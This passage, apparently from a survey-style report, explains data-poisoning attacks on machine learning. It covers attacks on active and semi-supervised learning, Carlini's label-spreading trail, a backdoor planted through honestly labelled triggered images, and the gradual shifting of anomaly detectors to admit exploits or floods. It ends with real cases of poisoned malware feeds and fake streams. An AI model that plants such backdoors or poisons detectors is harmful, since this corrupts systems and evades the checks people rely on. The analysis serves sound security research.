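The attack in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Active Transfer Learning* (Müller and Böttinger, 2021) avoids both problems. The injected images look like ordinary photographs, and the attacker doesn't need to know the learner's boundary or its rule for choosing examples.

The attack targets active learners that use transfer learning. In transfer learning, a large network trained on another task turns each image into a list of features, and a small classifier, called the head, learns from these features. This approach works well with few labels. The large network is often a public model such as ResNet-50, so the attacker can download a copy and experiment on it.

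The attacker takes ordinary images from several classes and alters them slightly, so that the network gives them all the same features. If f(x) is the list of features for an image x, the attacker looks for the change δ that minimises

‖f(x + δ) − μ‖ + β‖δ‖,

where μ is the list of features that all the injected images should share. The first term pulls the features towards μ, and the second keeps the change small, with β setting the balance. Müller and Böttinger used a list of zeros for μ, partly because genuine images almost never have such features.

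A person correctly labels three injected images as a bird, a horse and a dog, but all three give the head the same input. No setting of the head can fit all three labels, so its predictions for every other injected image stay uncertain, and the learner keeps selecting more of them for labelling.

In each experiment, the learner started with 20 genuine labels and made 500 requests. The pool contained 500 injected examples, split equally among the classes. Müller and Böttinger tested one-layer and two-layer heads on two sets of photographs and a set of spoken commands. The attack fractions in the table come from their reported ratios of injected to genuine examples.

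| Data | Attack fraction | Injected examples chosen: one layer, two layers | Accuracy, one layer | Accuracy, two layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 photographs | 11% | 100%, 86% | 86% → 35% | 84% → 70% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 1.3% | 100%, 83% | 43% → 27% | 43% → 34% |
| Spoken commands | 1.6% | 100%, 99.8% | 25% → 14% | 26% → 14% |

The attack controlled the selection almost completely. With a one-layer head, all 500 requests went to injected examples in all three datasets. The effect on accuracy varied more. The 51-point fall that Müller and Böttinger emphasise happened in only one of the six cases, which had by far the highest attack fraction. With a second layer, the same images lowered accuracy by 14 points. On CIFAR-10 and the spoken commands, the learner performed poorly even without an attack, compared with the accuracy of about 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

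Much of the damage may have come from wasted requests. A one-layer head multiplies each feature by a weight and adds a constant for each class. If every feature is zero, training on the example can change the constants but not the weights, so the head learns nothing about birds or horses. The injected images' features were only close to zero, so they may have affected the weights a little. Müller and Böttinger do not report the accuracy of a head trained on just the first 20 labels, which would show how much harm the injected examples did beyond using up the requests.

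Preparing each example took one to two minutes on a laptop processor, or about 16 hours for 500 STL-10 images. The attack depends on the large network staying fixed, and it stopped working when Müller and Böttinger trained the network along with the head. However, training both requires many more labels than an active learner has at the start.

### A backdoor with honest labels

An attacker who ruins a model's accuracy will probably be noticed. In *Double-Cross Attacks*, Sanchez Vicarte, Wang and Fletcher (2021) used active learning for a less noticeable integrity attack, planting a backdoor. A backdoored model works normally except on inputs that contain a particular pattern, called the trigger.

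Their example is a website that uses a classifier to block racist advertisements and regularly retrains it on newly labelled ones. The attack runs as follows:

1. The attacker trains a generator to produce a faint pattern that makes the classifier unsure about an image without catching a person's eye.
2. The attacker adds this trigger to harmless advertisements and uploads them.
3. The classifier is unsure about them, so the website sends them to human annotators, who correctly label them acceptable.
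4. The classifier retrains. The same pattern appeared every time with the same label, so the classifier learns to associate the two.
5. The attacker adds the trigger to racist advertisements, usually in a brighter version, and the classifier accepts them.

A stronger pattern makes the classifier less sure but is easier to see, so the generator has to balance the two effects. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues penalise patterns that are too strong and patterns that leave a large margin between the classifier's two highest probabilities. An attacker who can see only the classifier's final answer cannot calculate this margin, so they treat a wrong answer as a sign of uncertainty.

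On ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, the backdoored classifier gave triggered images the attacker's chosen label more than 90% of the time, with no loss of accuracy on normal images. The injected images made up less than 0.1% of the training data, but that share understates how concentrated the attack is, as it does with fake ratings of an obscure film. In one case the attacker injected 778 images, equivalent to about 60% of an average ImageNet class, which has about 1,280 images.

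The attack was less successful on smaller images. In these experiments, the attacker saw only the classifier's answers, which is the harder setting, and the classifier was retrained for 50 rounds. On CIFAR-10, the average success rate over the ten classes was 68%, with about 28 injected images per round against 5,000 genuine images in the class. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, it was 48%, with about 283 injected images against 7,326. An attacker can also spread the injected images over several rounds. On one ImageNet class, 256 images in each of two rounds had more effect than 512 in a single round.

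The attacker needs up to about 520,000 queries to the classifier to train the generator. Operators who limit or monitor queries to their website might notice this long before any suspicious images arrive.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues also tested whether real people would label the images as the attacker wants. In June 2020, they set up their own classifier on Amazon SageMaker, a commercial service that combines active learning with paid annotators, using its default selection rule and without warning the annotators about tampering. All the triggered images passed the selection rule, and the annotators gave 98.1% of them the label the attacker wanted. They labelled 99.1% of untouched images correctly. This is better evidence about human labellers than the simulated labelling in the other experiments, but it covers only selection and labelling. The success rates after retraining come from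 the laboratory.

In a Delft thesis, Mendez (2025) singles out backdoors among the new security threats that active learning introduces.

### When the model writes its own labels

In active learning, a person checks each example before the model trains on it. Semi-supervised learning removes this check for most of the data, because the model guesses labels for the unlabelled examples and trains on those guesses as if they were correct.

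In *A Misleading Attack against Semi-supervised Learning for Intrusion Detection*, Zhu, Long and colleagues (2010) exploited this in software that detects break-ins on computer networks. They showed that fake unlabelled records could make the software miss some intrusions. They proposed active learning as a remedy. Three of the four researchers later co-wrote the 2012 attack on active learning.

Label propagation, an older form of semi-supervised learning, shows most clearly how a guess spreads. The software links similar examples in a graph. Labelled examples keep their labels, and each unlabelled example repeatedly takes the average of its neighbours' scores until the scores settle. Suppose spam messages score 1, legitimate ones score 0, and anything above 0.5 counts as spam. If a message T has only one neighbour, a labelled legitimate message, T scores 0.

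Now an attacker injects a message similar to both T and a labelled spam message, so the software links it to each. T's score is the average of 0 and the injected message's score, which is itself the average of T's score and 1. The scores settle at 1/3 for T and 2/3 for the injected message. With three such messages, T's score rises to 0.6, and the software marks this legitimate message as spam even though every label is correct.

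In general, suppose T has d labelled legitimate neighbours, and the attacker builds k separate chains of m injected messages each, from a labelled spam message to T. If all links count equally, T's score is

(k/(m + 1)) ÷ (d + k/(m + 1)).

The attacker succeeds when k is greater than d(m + 1). Under single linkage, one chain was enough to merge two clusters, but here longer chains have less influence, and T's genuine neighbours counteract it. In real graphs, more similar examples have stronger links, so an attacker could also reduce the number of chains needed by using very close copies of T.

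### A trail of pictures

Carlini (2021) attacked neural networks in a similar way in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*. He calls this the first attack on semi-supervised learning, which overlooks the 2010 work on intrusion detection. However, he tested his attack much more widely and on far more accurate methods.

The attacker wants the trained model to give a particular image a wrong label, such as calling a picture of a swan a heron. In the basic version, the attacker knows one labelled picture of a heron in the training set. The attacker then adds a trail of unlabelled pictures that changes gradually from the heron into the swan, much like a line of bridge points between two clusters. If x′ is the heron and x\* the swan, each injected picture is

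(1 − α)x′ + αx\*,

where α runs from 0 for the heron to 1 for the swan. A picture with α = 0.25 is three quarters heron and one quarter swan, blended pixel by pixel.

Early in training, the model learns to classify the labelled heron correctly. Neural networks usually give similar inputs similar outputs, so the model soon becomes confident that the first pictures on the trail are herons too. Some methods set an explicit threshold, such as UDA, which treats a guess as a label once its confidence reaches 0.95. The model then trains on these pictures as herons, which makes it more confident about the next ones, and so on until it reaches the swan.

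Carlini checked this by saving the model's predictions throughout a training run with ten classes. At first, the model gave every picture on the trail a probability of about 10% for the attacker's label. After ten passes through the data, it recognised the labelled picture, and it then assigned the same label to the other pictures in order along the trail. It assigned the label to the target at about the eightieth pass.

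### How often the trail reached its target

The main experiments used three datasets and the three most accurate methods of the time, MixMatch, UDA and FixMatch. CIFAR-10 and SVHN had 40 labelled images each, and STL-10 had 1,000. Each entry in the table shows how many of eight attempts succeeded when the injected images made up 0.1% or 0.5% of the unlabelled data.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 0.1% | CIFAR-10, 0.5% | SVHN, 0.1% | SVHN, 0.5% | STL-10, 0.1% | STL-10, 0.5% |
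|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixMatch | 5 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| UDA | 5 | 8 | 5 | 6 | – | – |
| FixMatch | 7 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 8 |

Overall, 67% of the attempts succeeded with 0.1% of the unlabelled data poisoned, and 91% succeeded with 0.5%. The models' accuracy on other images did not change, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the attack. Carlini notes that comparable earlier attacks on fully labelled data, in which every injected image was correctly labelled, needed to poison 1% of the data.

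Seven successes in eight attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 47% to almost 100%. Carlini could not easily run more attempts because a single FixMatch run took 20 hours on a graphics processor for CIFAR-10 and more than five days for STL-10.

Carlini ran one much larger experiment, with 1,600 combinations of starting and target images. To save time, he used half the unlabelled data and a quarter of the training, and the success rate fell to 51%. The rate varied with the label the attacker wanted, from 25% for "horse" to 85% for labels such as "bird" and "cat". Some images were also much easier to attack than others, and he found no explanation for this.

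The spacing of the pictures also mattered. For CIFAR-10, 0.1% means about 50 images. The best of eleven patterns placed them three times as densely near the labelled picture as near the target, so the average step in α was about 0.013 at the start of the trail and 0.04 at the end. Another pattern, with a density proportional to (1 − α)², failed in all eight attempts. The label usually spread to about α = 0.9 and then stopped. This pattern leaves a large gap at the end, since on average fewer than one of the 50 images has an α above 0.8, compared with six in the best pattern. When a pattern had too few images near the labelled picture, the label often failed to spread at the start, but it always reached the target once it had got past a quarter of the way.

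### Are better learners easier to fool?

FixMatch was the most accurate of the three methods, and the attack succeeded against it most often. The attack rarely succeeded against four older methods, which had an accuracy of about 60% on CIFAR-10. Carlini suspects that better methods learn more from unlabelled data, including the data the attacker supplied. He concludes that progress in training methods will probably make the problem worse.

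To test this, he made the newer methods less accurate by using slightly smaller models and fewer training steps, and found that the attack succeeded less often. But shorter training also gives the label less time to travel along the trail, which took about 80 passes in the run described above, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of accuracy from that of training time. Carlini also acknowledges that he may have unintentionally designed the attack to suit the newer methods, though he considers this unlikely because the attack is so simple.

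More labels improve a model's accuracy and leave it with less to infer, but they didn't make every method harder to poison. When Carlini increased the number of labelled CIFAR-10 images from 40 to 4,000, successful attacks on MixMatch fell from five out of eight to one, while those on FixMatch, the most vulnerable method, stayed at seven.

### Attacks without a known labelled example

An attacker may not know any of the labelled images. Carlini first tried starting the trail from an arbitrary picture of a heron. The model gave both ends of the trail the same label, but that label was rarely "heron", and often neither "heron" nor "swan". By chance, the model had become confident about some blended picture in the middle, and the label it assigned there spread in both directions.

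He connected the starting picture to other pictures with further trails to make the correct guess more likely. With 1% injected images, half of 48 attempts then produced the label the attacker wanted, and with 0.5% about a third did. The target got a wrong label in every attempt, so an attacker who only wants a malicious file to lose its correct label would succeed more often than these rates suggest.

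Blended images look strange, so even someone without the expertise to label them could discard them. Carlini therefore also used a GAN to generate sequences in which every image between the two endpoints looked realistic. With 1% injected images, nine of ten attempts succeeded.

The attack gets easier if the victim starts from a model that the attacker also has. The attacker can then search for a slightly altered swan that the model already classifies as a heron and begin the trail there. This makes the trail much shorter, so the label reaches the target sooner.

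*Poisoning Semi-supervised Federated Learning via Unlabeled Data* (2020) applies the same principle to federated learning, where many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. The poisoned unlabelled data again mislead the training by spreading a label from a labelled image to images near it.

The way the label spreads can also help a defender detect injected examples. Carlini proposes two defences that try to find these examples and remove them from the unlabelled data. One monitors how the model's predictions develop during training, and he reports that it separated injected from genuine examples perfectly. Elsewhere in the paper, however, he describes the two defences as a partial remedy.

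## Why is a small fraction of the data sometimes enough?

Two injected images were enough to break up a clustering of 990 digits, but the computed attack on matrix factorisation did barely more damage than random ratings until there was one fake user for every ten genuine ones. One way to understand the difference is to ask what would happen if the genuine data doubled while the attacker added the same samples. Damage that roughly halves depends on the fraction of the data that is injected, while damage that stays the same depends on the number of injected samples, in which case collecting more data gives no protection.

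### How far can injected points move an average?

The average is a good place to start because its response to poisoning is easy to calculate. Suppose n genuine points have the mean μ, and an attacker adds m points, none farther than B from μ. The attack fraction is ε = m/(n + m), and the new mean is

(1 − ε)μ + ε × (mean of the injected points).

The mean therefore moves by ε times the distance between μ and the mean of the injected points. That distance cannot exceed B, so

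shift ≤ εB.

The attacker reaches this limit by putting every injected point in the same place, at distance B. With 95 genuine points, 5 injected points and B = 10, the mean moves by at most 0.5. With 190 genuine points, the same 5 move it by at most 0.26.

Without a limit on B, a single point can move the mean as far as the attacker likes. Statisticians measure this with the breakdown point, the smallest fraction of bad data that can move an estimate arbitrarily far. It is practically zero for the mean and 50% for the median. If the attacker adds 5 very large values to 95 genuine ones, the median moves up by two or three places among the genuine values, no matter how large the added ones are. For data with a bell-shaped distribution, that is about 0.07 standard deviations.

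An estimator with a high breakdown point can still jump a long way. If 50 genuine values are 0 and 51 are 10, the median is 10. Two injected zeros lower it to 0, while the mean falls by only about 0.1. The median is fragile here because the genuine data have a gap where it lies.

Single-linkage is fragile for a similar reason, because one closest pair decides each merge, however many other samples there are. *Accelerating data-driven algorithm selection for combinatorial partitioning problems* (2024) gives an example without an attacker. Points lie on a line at intervals of 1, except for the last point, which is slightly farther from its neighbor. If the analyst asks for two clusters, single-linkage separates the last point from all the others. Deleting one random point from the middle of the line leaves a gap of 2, and single-linkage splits the data there instead, perhaps into two halves.

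### A detector that follows its data

*Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) studies a poisoning attack on a mean that a security tool keeps updating. The tool stores n requests to a web server and accepts a new request if it lies within a radius r of their mean. Because normal traffic changes, the tool adds accepted requests to its data and recomputes the mean.

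To get the tool to accept an exploit (a request that breaks into the server), the attacker sends requests that lie just inside the accepted region, on the side nearest the exploit. Each one pulls the centre slightly that way, and the accepted region moves with it until it includes the exploit.

Let D be the distance the centre has moved, measured in radii, and i the number of injected requests. If the tool never forgets a request, each new one counts for less than the one before, and

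D ≤ ln(1 + i/n).

Kloft and Laskov credit this result to earlier work by Nelson and Joseph. If the tool instead keeps its data at a fixed size, for example by removing an average request whenever it adds a new one, then D = i/n. With n = 1,000, moving the centre by five radii takes at least 147,000 injected requests if the tool keeps all its data, but only 5,000 if the data stays at a fixed size.

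Long memory helps less when an exploit is much closer than five radii, as real exploits were in Kloft and Laskov's tests. They tried 20 types of exploit against normal traffic from a research institute's web server, and the centre had to move by only 0.06 to 0.18 radii. For the most distant exploit, the two formulas give 196 and 179 requests, so remembering everything would hardly have helped.

They also tried removing the stored request nearest to each new one, which should preserve more of the genuine data. This slowed the attacker considerably on artificial data with few dimensions, but helped very little with 100 dimensions.

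#### When genuine requests keep arriving

These formulas assume that the attacker sends all the new traffic. If genuine requests arrive too, they pull the centre back. Suppose the attacker sends a share ν of the traffic. On average, each new request moves the centre forward by ν/n radii because of the attacker and back by (1 − ν)D/n because of the genuine users. The two effects balance when

D = ν/(1 − ν),

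and the expected displacement never exceeds this value, however long the attack lasts.

This limit is almost the same as for an ordinary mean. If the accepted region stayed fixed, B would be one radius and the centre could move by ν radii. But the region moves with the centre, so the attacker can eventually place requests 1 + D radii from the original centre. Solving D = ν(1 + D) gives the formula above. For an attacker with 5% of the traffic, the feedback from the tool's own decisions raises the limit only from 0.050 to 0.053 radii.

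An attacker therefore needs at least D/(1 + D) of the traffic, which ranged from 5.5% to 15.2% for the 20 exploits. When Kloft and Laskov simulated the attack for the exploit that needed 15.2%, it succeeded with 16% of the traffic and failed with 14%. On a site with a million genuine requests a day, 15.2% would mean injecting about 179,000 requests, and that number would double if the genuine traffic doubled.

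The limit depends on the tool accepting every genuine request. If the centre has moved so far that the tool rejects some of them, those requests no longer pull the centre back. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2012) also derives bounds for an attacker who must keep the false-alarm rate low.

### Adding variation instead of moving the mean

An attacker can also do damage without moving the average. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which data vary most. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) describes attacks on a detector that uses PCA to learn the normal pattern of network traffic. The detector keeps the four main directions and raises an alarm when a measurement lies too far from the space they span.

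An attacker can inflate the variance more easily than move the mean, because variance depends on squared distances. Suppose genuine data have a variance of 4 in one direction and 1 in a perpendicular direction. The attacker adds points that form 5% of the resulting data, placing them at distance 8 from the mean along the second direction, half on each side. The mean doesn't move, but the variance in the second direction rises to 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 64 = 4.15, while the variance in the first falls to 0.95 × 4 = 3.8. The second direction now has the greatest variance, so a detector that keeps only the direction of greatest variance will treat large movements along it as normal.

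Rubinstein and colleagues used data from Abilene, a US research network with 12 nodes. Their attacker controls one node and plans a denial-of-service attack that floods the route from that node to another. In the week before the attack, the attacker sends varying amounts of junk traffic along this route. The detector learns that traffic on the route varies a lot, so it is less likely to detect the flood.

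| Junk traffic sent beforehand | Chance of detecting the flood |
|---|---|
| None | 96% |
| One week, 4% extra traffic on the route | 92% |
| One week, 10% extra | 76% |
| Three weeks, increasing by 5% each week | 50% |

The three-week attack sends slightly more junk traffic each week. After training on one week's junk, the detector is less likely to flag the larger amount the next week. If the increases compound, traffic in the third week is about 16% above normal, so some of the extra damage may come from the larger amount of junk rather than the gradual increase.

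The percentages in the table measure traffic volume, not the share of measurements altered. Although the volume is small, in one version of the attack the attacker adds junk traffic in a random half of the five-minute intervals, which alters about half of the week's measurements on the route.

Other detectors that retrain on new data may be harder to poison. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) used two methods to generate poison samples against neural networks that detect attacks on industrial control systems. They concluded that such detectors are more robust to poisoning than systems in areas such as malware detection and image processing.

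### What can theory guarantee for clustering?

Bridge points work when the analyst fixes the cut distance. If the analyst instead fixes the number of clusters, the attacker can add a point far from everything else. In the bridge example, the six programs are at 0, 0.9, 2, 5, 6.1 and 7. Suppose the analyst always asks for two clusters and the attacker adds a program at 15. Single-linkage, complete-linkage and average-linkage all merge the six genuine programs before any of them joins the new one, so the analyst gets one cluster with all six and another with only the injected program.

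K-means makes the same mistake here because it tries to minimize the total squared distance from samples to their cluster centres. This total is 42.5 if the injected program has its own cluster and 64.3 if it joins 5, 6.1 and 7.

Doubling the genuine data, so that there are two programs at each value, protects k-means but not the linkage methods. The linkage methods still put all the genuine programs together. The k-means objective, which the algorithm tries to minimize, is now 85.0 if the genuine clusters are merged and 76.9 if they are kept apart, so k-means keeps the original grouping.

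An attacker could still defeat k-means with a more distant point. *Robustness and Outliers* explains that a sufficiently extreme outlier always ends up in a cluster of its own, which forces at least two of the original clusters to merge. Limiting each feature to the range of the genuine data would exclude the program at 15, but when there are many features, a point within those limits can still be far from all the data, as the random digit images are.

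Ackerman, Ben-David and colleagues (2013) proved general versions of both results in *Clustering Oligarchies*. They showed that when the analyst asks for k clusters, k − 1 added points can put all the genuine data into one cluster. This applies to any algorithm that always finds well-separated clusters when they exist, including the three linkage methods. It can happen however large the genuine dataset is, even if its clusters are equal in size and very far apart compared with their width.

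#### The guarantee for k-means

For k-means, they proved an upper limit on the damage under these assumptions:

- no two points, genuine or injected, are more than 1 apart;
- the genuine data form k clusters, each no wider than s;
- no cluster contains more than a share β of the genuine data;
- any two genuine points in different clusters are more than α times as far apart as any two in the same cluster.

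If the attacker adds m points to n genuine ones, and k-means finds the best possible grouping, the share of genuine pairs that change is at most

(8/α²) × (1 + 4m/(s²n)) + 2kβ².

This share is the square of d divided by its maximum, where d is the distance measure from the 2013 clustering attack.

The injected samples affect the limit only through m/n, the ratio of injected to genuine samples, so doubling the genuine data halves their contribution. Suppose there are ten equal clusters with s = 0.04 and α = 20. If the attacker adds one point for every 1,000 genuine ones, at most 27% of pairs change. With one for every 100, the limit is 72%.

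The guarantee is weak even with few injected points because the last term, 2kβ², cannot be smaller than 2/k. With two clusters, it is at least 1, so the theorem allows every pair to change. With ten equal clusters, it is 0.2, which allows 20% of pairs to change, about as many as if five of the clusters merged into one. K-means may do much better in practice, but the theorem doesn't show it. A limit on the share of changed pairs also offers little protection to a rare malware family, which could merge into a larger cluster without changing many pairs.

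The separation requirement is demanding too. For k-means, the limit is below 100% only if α is more than about 2.8, but the six programs satisfy the condition only for α below 1.5. *Clustering is Easy When ....What?* (2015) criticises similar assumptions in theorems about how quickly an algorithm can find good clusters, because those theorems gave the desired speed only when the clusters were more clearly separated than one would expect in practice.

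#### Other ways to tolerate added points

An algorithm that ignores the data and always returns the same answer would be perfectly robust, as Ben-David and Haghtalab (2014) point out in *Clustering in the Presence of Background Noise*. They interpret the results of Ackerman and colleagues as showing, roughly, that no algorithm can both be robust to added points and find every well-separated grouping.

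Hierarchical clustering can avoid relying on a single closest pair. The algorithm in *Robust Hierarchical Clustering* (2014) connects points by how many near neighbours they share. Its guarantee holds with up to a certain fraction of bad points, provided that genuine points in different clusters have few neighbours in common. A lone bridge point is then much less useful to an attacker.

Kushagra, Samadi and Ben-David (2016), in *Finding Meaningful Cluster Structure Amidst Background Noise*, proved results that hold for any fraction of noise, provided the noise doesn't form significantly large clusters of its own. Random errors may well meet this condition, but an attacker can break it by submitting many similar samples.

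### Where does the attacker's leverage come from?

The attacks on clustering, recommenders, active learning and semi-supervised learning use four sources of leverage:

| Source of leverage | What governs the damage | Where a small attack did little |
|---|---|---|
| The result depends on a few points, as in single-linkage | The number of injected samples compared with the number needed to bridge a gap | Random points in the malware experiments |
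| The system has little data about an item | The fraction of that item's ratings that are fake | Neural recommender NCF, where popular venues gained 0.8 percentage points |
| The learner selects unusual samples for labelling | The number of injected samples compared with the number of label requests | The two-feature experiment, where the learner recovered after about 15 requests |
| The model trains on labels it assigned itself | The number of samples needed to carry a label to the target, and how many genuine samples oppose it | Older semi-supervised methods, which the attack rarely fooled |

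For recommenders, the effect of doubling the genuine data depends on the item. A frequently rated film will probably receive twice as many genuine ratings, so the attacker will need about twice as many fake ones. But a film released this morning has few or no ratings, however large the site is, so extra genuine users do little to protect it.

In active learning, the number of labels usually depends on how much time people have to label, not on the number of unlabelled examples. Doubling the pool of genuine messages therefore helps only if the filter is less sure about some of the new messages than about the injected ones.

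Feedback is harder to classify because its effect depends on how strongly genuine data oppose it. The moving centre was also updated using its own decisions, but genuine requests kept pulling it back, so the attacker's share of the traffic set a firm limit on the attack. When a label spreads through a graph of similar examples, the attacker only has to outweigh the target's genuine neighbours. More data may or may not add neighbours in that part of the graph.

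In his experiments on neural networks, Carlini varied the percentage of injected images. This changes both their number and their fraction of the dataset, so the results don't show which matters more. A trail of injected images needs enough of them to keep its steps short, which suggests that the number matters. Testing this would require using the same trail in datasets of different sizes and giving the label equal time to spread.

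### Is the lack of labels to blame?

Single-linkage and k-means both work without labels, yet doubling the genuine data affected them very differently. Classifiers that learn from labelled examples can be vulnerable too. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* presents a method for computing harmful training points for one such classifier. A support vector machine also depends on few points, because its boundary is determined by the training examples on or near the margin and any on the wrong side.

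An even simpler classifier gives each new example the label of its nearest training example. One mislabelled training example can therefore set the label of every new example closest to it, no matter how many genuine examples lie elsewhere. Single-linkage clustering has much the same weakness, although it uses no labels.

Correct labels don't prevent poisoning either. A spammer can send messages containing thousands of ordinary words, and the recipient will correctly mark them as spam. A filter that scores words separately may then treat those words as signs of spam and block legitimate mail.

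Labels can still make an attack harder if someone trustworthy assigns them. Carlini's attack on unlabelled data often worked with a tenth of the poisoned share that comparable attacks on labelled data needed, but the learning methods also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of labels. Attackers clearly face one fewer obstacle when the data is unlabelled, because nobody has to look at an injected sample and agree on what it is.

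Labels also help an operator notice damage. Someone who runs a spam filter can test it on messages with known labels and see its accuracy fall after an availability attack, but an analyst who clusters unfamiliar malware has no known labels to test against.

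## Have such attacks happened outside the laboratory?

Public evidence shows that people have deliberately fed misleading files to malware-sharing services and fake activity to online platforms. The cases include documented events, allegations, and demonstrations meant to expose a weakness. Very few include evidence about what a model learned. The public evidence is also bound to be incomplete, because an analyst who cannot tell that her clusters are wrong will not report an attack on them.

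### Mutant ransomware on VirusTotal

The case closest to the 2014 malware scenario is an incident in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, dates the incident to 2020. Researchers at the antivirus company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family and found that someone had submitted many samples of it to a virus-sharing platform within a short time. The samples had the same compile time, and their code was between 74% and 98% similar. The unknown sender had used a tool called metame, which rewrites a program's code, to turn one genuine sample into many "mutant" variants.

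Most of the mutants would not run, but several antivirus vendors still labelled them as members of the family. According to MITRE, the mutants also poisoned the dataset that one or more machine-learning models used to recognise the family. In its entry, MITRE does not mention clustering, cite any references or say how much any model changed.

These files would probably have had little effect on a behavioural tool like Malheur, because a program that crashes immediately leaves almost no log. The mutants were also variants of a single family, so they were unlikely to serve as bridge points, which have to lie between two clusters. The incident supports the assumption that outsiders can get many misleading samples into a shared collection, but it provides no evidence that they know where the gaps between clusters are.

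### Clean files that looked infected

An earlier series of attacks on antivirus companies is better documented, although nobody has established who was responsible. *Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals* (Menn, 2015) reported claims by two anonymous former employees of the antivirus company Kaspersky Lab. They said the company had secretly tricked rivals' products into treating harmless files as malicious, on and off for more than ten years, mostly between 2009 and 2013. They also said its co-founder, Eugene Kaspersky, had ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish smaller companies he thought were copying his software.

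In the method the former employees described, an engineer would take an important file found on many PCs, insert malicious code, and send the altered file anonymously to VirusTotal. Rival companies' products would flag it. If the altered file was similar enough to the original, those products might then flag the original too and disable it on customers' computers.

Kaspersky Lab (2015) called the accusations "meritless and simply false". It said that it had also been a victim in 2012, when an unknown source uploaded bad files to VirusTotal. It added that leading antivirus vendors met privately in Berlin in October 2013 to discuss the attacks. Boris Sharov, the head of its Russian competitor Dr.Web, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that it was not clear to him that Kaspersky Lab would have deliberately attacked another antivirus firm.

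Other companies confirmed the attacks but did not confirm who was responsible. Dennis Batchelder, who directed antimalware research at Microsoft, told Reuters that in March 2013 many customers complained that Microsoft's antivirus program had quarantined some printer code. After about six hours, he found that someone had put malicious code into a legitimate file, which still looked very similar to the untouched version. Over the following months, his team found thousands of good files altered in the same way. Avast found a wide range of doctored network drivers, and its chief operating officer suspected malware writers. AVG's former technology chief said that waves of bad samples arrived about four times a year for four years and stopped after the company introduced special filters. Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky Lab to the printer incident.

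These attacks affected detection, because whatever matched the altered file also matched the clean one. Nobody quoted by Reuters mentioned damage to clusters. The reports don't specify how far the matching relied on machine learning rather than signatures written by analysts, so the attacks are data poisoning only in a broad sense. But they worked in much the same way as the backdoor with honest labels. The altered files contained malicious code, so flagging them was correct, and the harm came from extending that verdict to a similar clean file.

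### Ten harmless files and fourteen wrong verdicts

Kaspersky Lab admits to one experiment. In 2010, according to Reuters, it created ten harmless files and told VirusTotal that it considered them malicious. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 other security companies had declared all ten dangerous. Kaspersky Lab says there were 20 files. Both numbers could be right if the company flagged only half of the files it uploaded.

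Dr.Web ran a similar test by sending slightly modified clean files to antivirus testing laboratories. Sharov told KrebsOnSecurity that seven products flagged the files at first and half of the products did a week later, although Dr.Web itself had never called them malicious.

Both tests showed that companies copied one another's verdicts. This matters to malware researchers, who often judge a clustering against antivirus labels. Malheur, for example, was judged against the majority verdict of six products. If some of those products copy another, six matching verdicts may represent only two or three independent judgements, and an attacker who misleads the copied product may mislead the others too. The problem had probably shrunk by 2015, when security executives told Reuters that companies had become less willing to accept a competitor's verdict.

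### A thousand accounts that never stopped listening

For recommenders, the strongest evidence of large-scale fake activity comes from a criminal case. Michael Smith, a North Carolina musician, used automated accounts to play songs he had uploaded to streaming services. WFAE's *NC man receives 18-month sentence in first-ever music stream fraud case* (2026) reports that he pleaded guilty in March 2026 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud and that a federal judge sentenced him on 6 October to 18 months in prison. He must also pay back almost $8.1 million.

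Smith ran the scheme from 2017 to 2024. He paid people to register accounts under fake names, bought hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs, and used software to play them billions of times. The indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (Department of Justice, 2024), lists Amazon Music, Apple Music, Spotify and YouTube Music among the services. Fortune (2024) reports the indictment's figures as about 661,000 streams a day and $1.2 million in royalties a year, or half a cent per stream. If a thousand accounts produced those streams, each account started a new song about every two minutes, day and night.

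Prosecutors said the bots played Smith's songs 80.9 million times through YouTube Music family plans in April 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *American jailed for commanding 10,000 bots to stream his own AI-generated songs*. That is about 2.7 million streams a day, four times the indictment's daily figure. Taylor Swift's entire catalogue had 9.3 million streams through the same type of plan that month.

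Smith knew that a sudden rise in plays of one song could alert the services' fraud detectors, so he spread the streams across his catalogue. He wrote to his alleged co-conspirators that they needed "a TON of songs fast" to get around anti-fraud policies. Across 100,000 songs, 661,000 streams a day is fewer than seven plays per song. An attacker who wanted a song recommended to other people would instead make every fake account play that song.

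Prosecutors described the harm as royalties lost by other musicians. The services may also have trained recommenders on the fake plays, but the effect on genuine listeners could have been small. If only bots played these songs, a recommender would have learned mainly that the bots liked them, and the bots' listening would have had little in common with anyone else's. The case is therefore strong evidence that someone can operate fake profiles at scale for years, but only weak evidence of how much those profiles change a recommender.

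### Fake reviews in the courts

Buying fake reviews is easier than creating fake listeners. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a report for the advocacy group Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, describes how sellers on Amazon and businesses on Google Maps offer free products or commissions in exchange for five-star reviews. They often find reviewers through Facebook, and specialised websites coordinate groups of people or bots.

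A hired reviewer with a genuine account has an advantage over the fake profiles computed in research papers. Li and colleagues used statistics to make fake users resemble normal ones, but the hired reviewer already has a real customer's normal history and only has to add one dishonest rating.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has had a rule against fake reviews since October 2024, with penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026) notes that the rule also covers star ratings without text, the kind of data that matrix factorisation learns from, and forbids buying or selling followers and views generated by bots. In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can fine companies up to 10% of their global turnover for breaching consumer law. The table shows recent enforcement by both agencies.

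| Authority and target | Date | What the authority suspects or alleges |
|---|---|---|
| FTC, ten unnamed companies | Warning letters, December 2025 | Possible breaches of the review rule |
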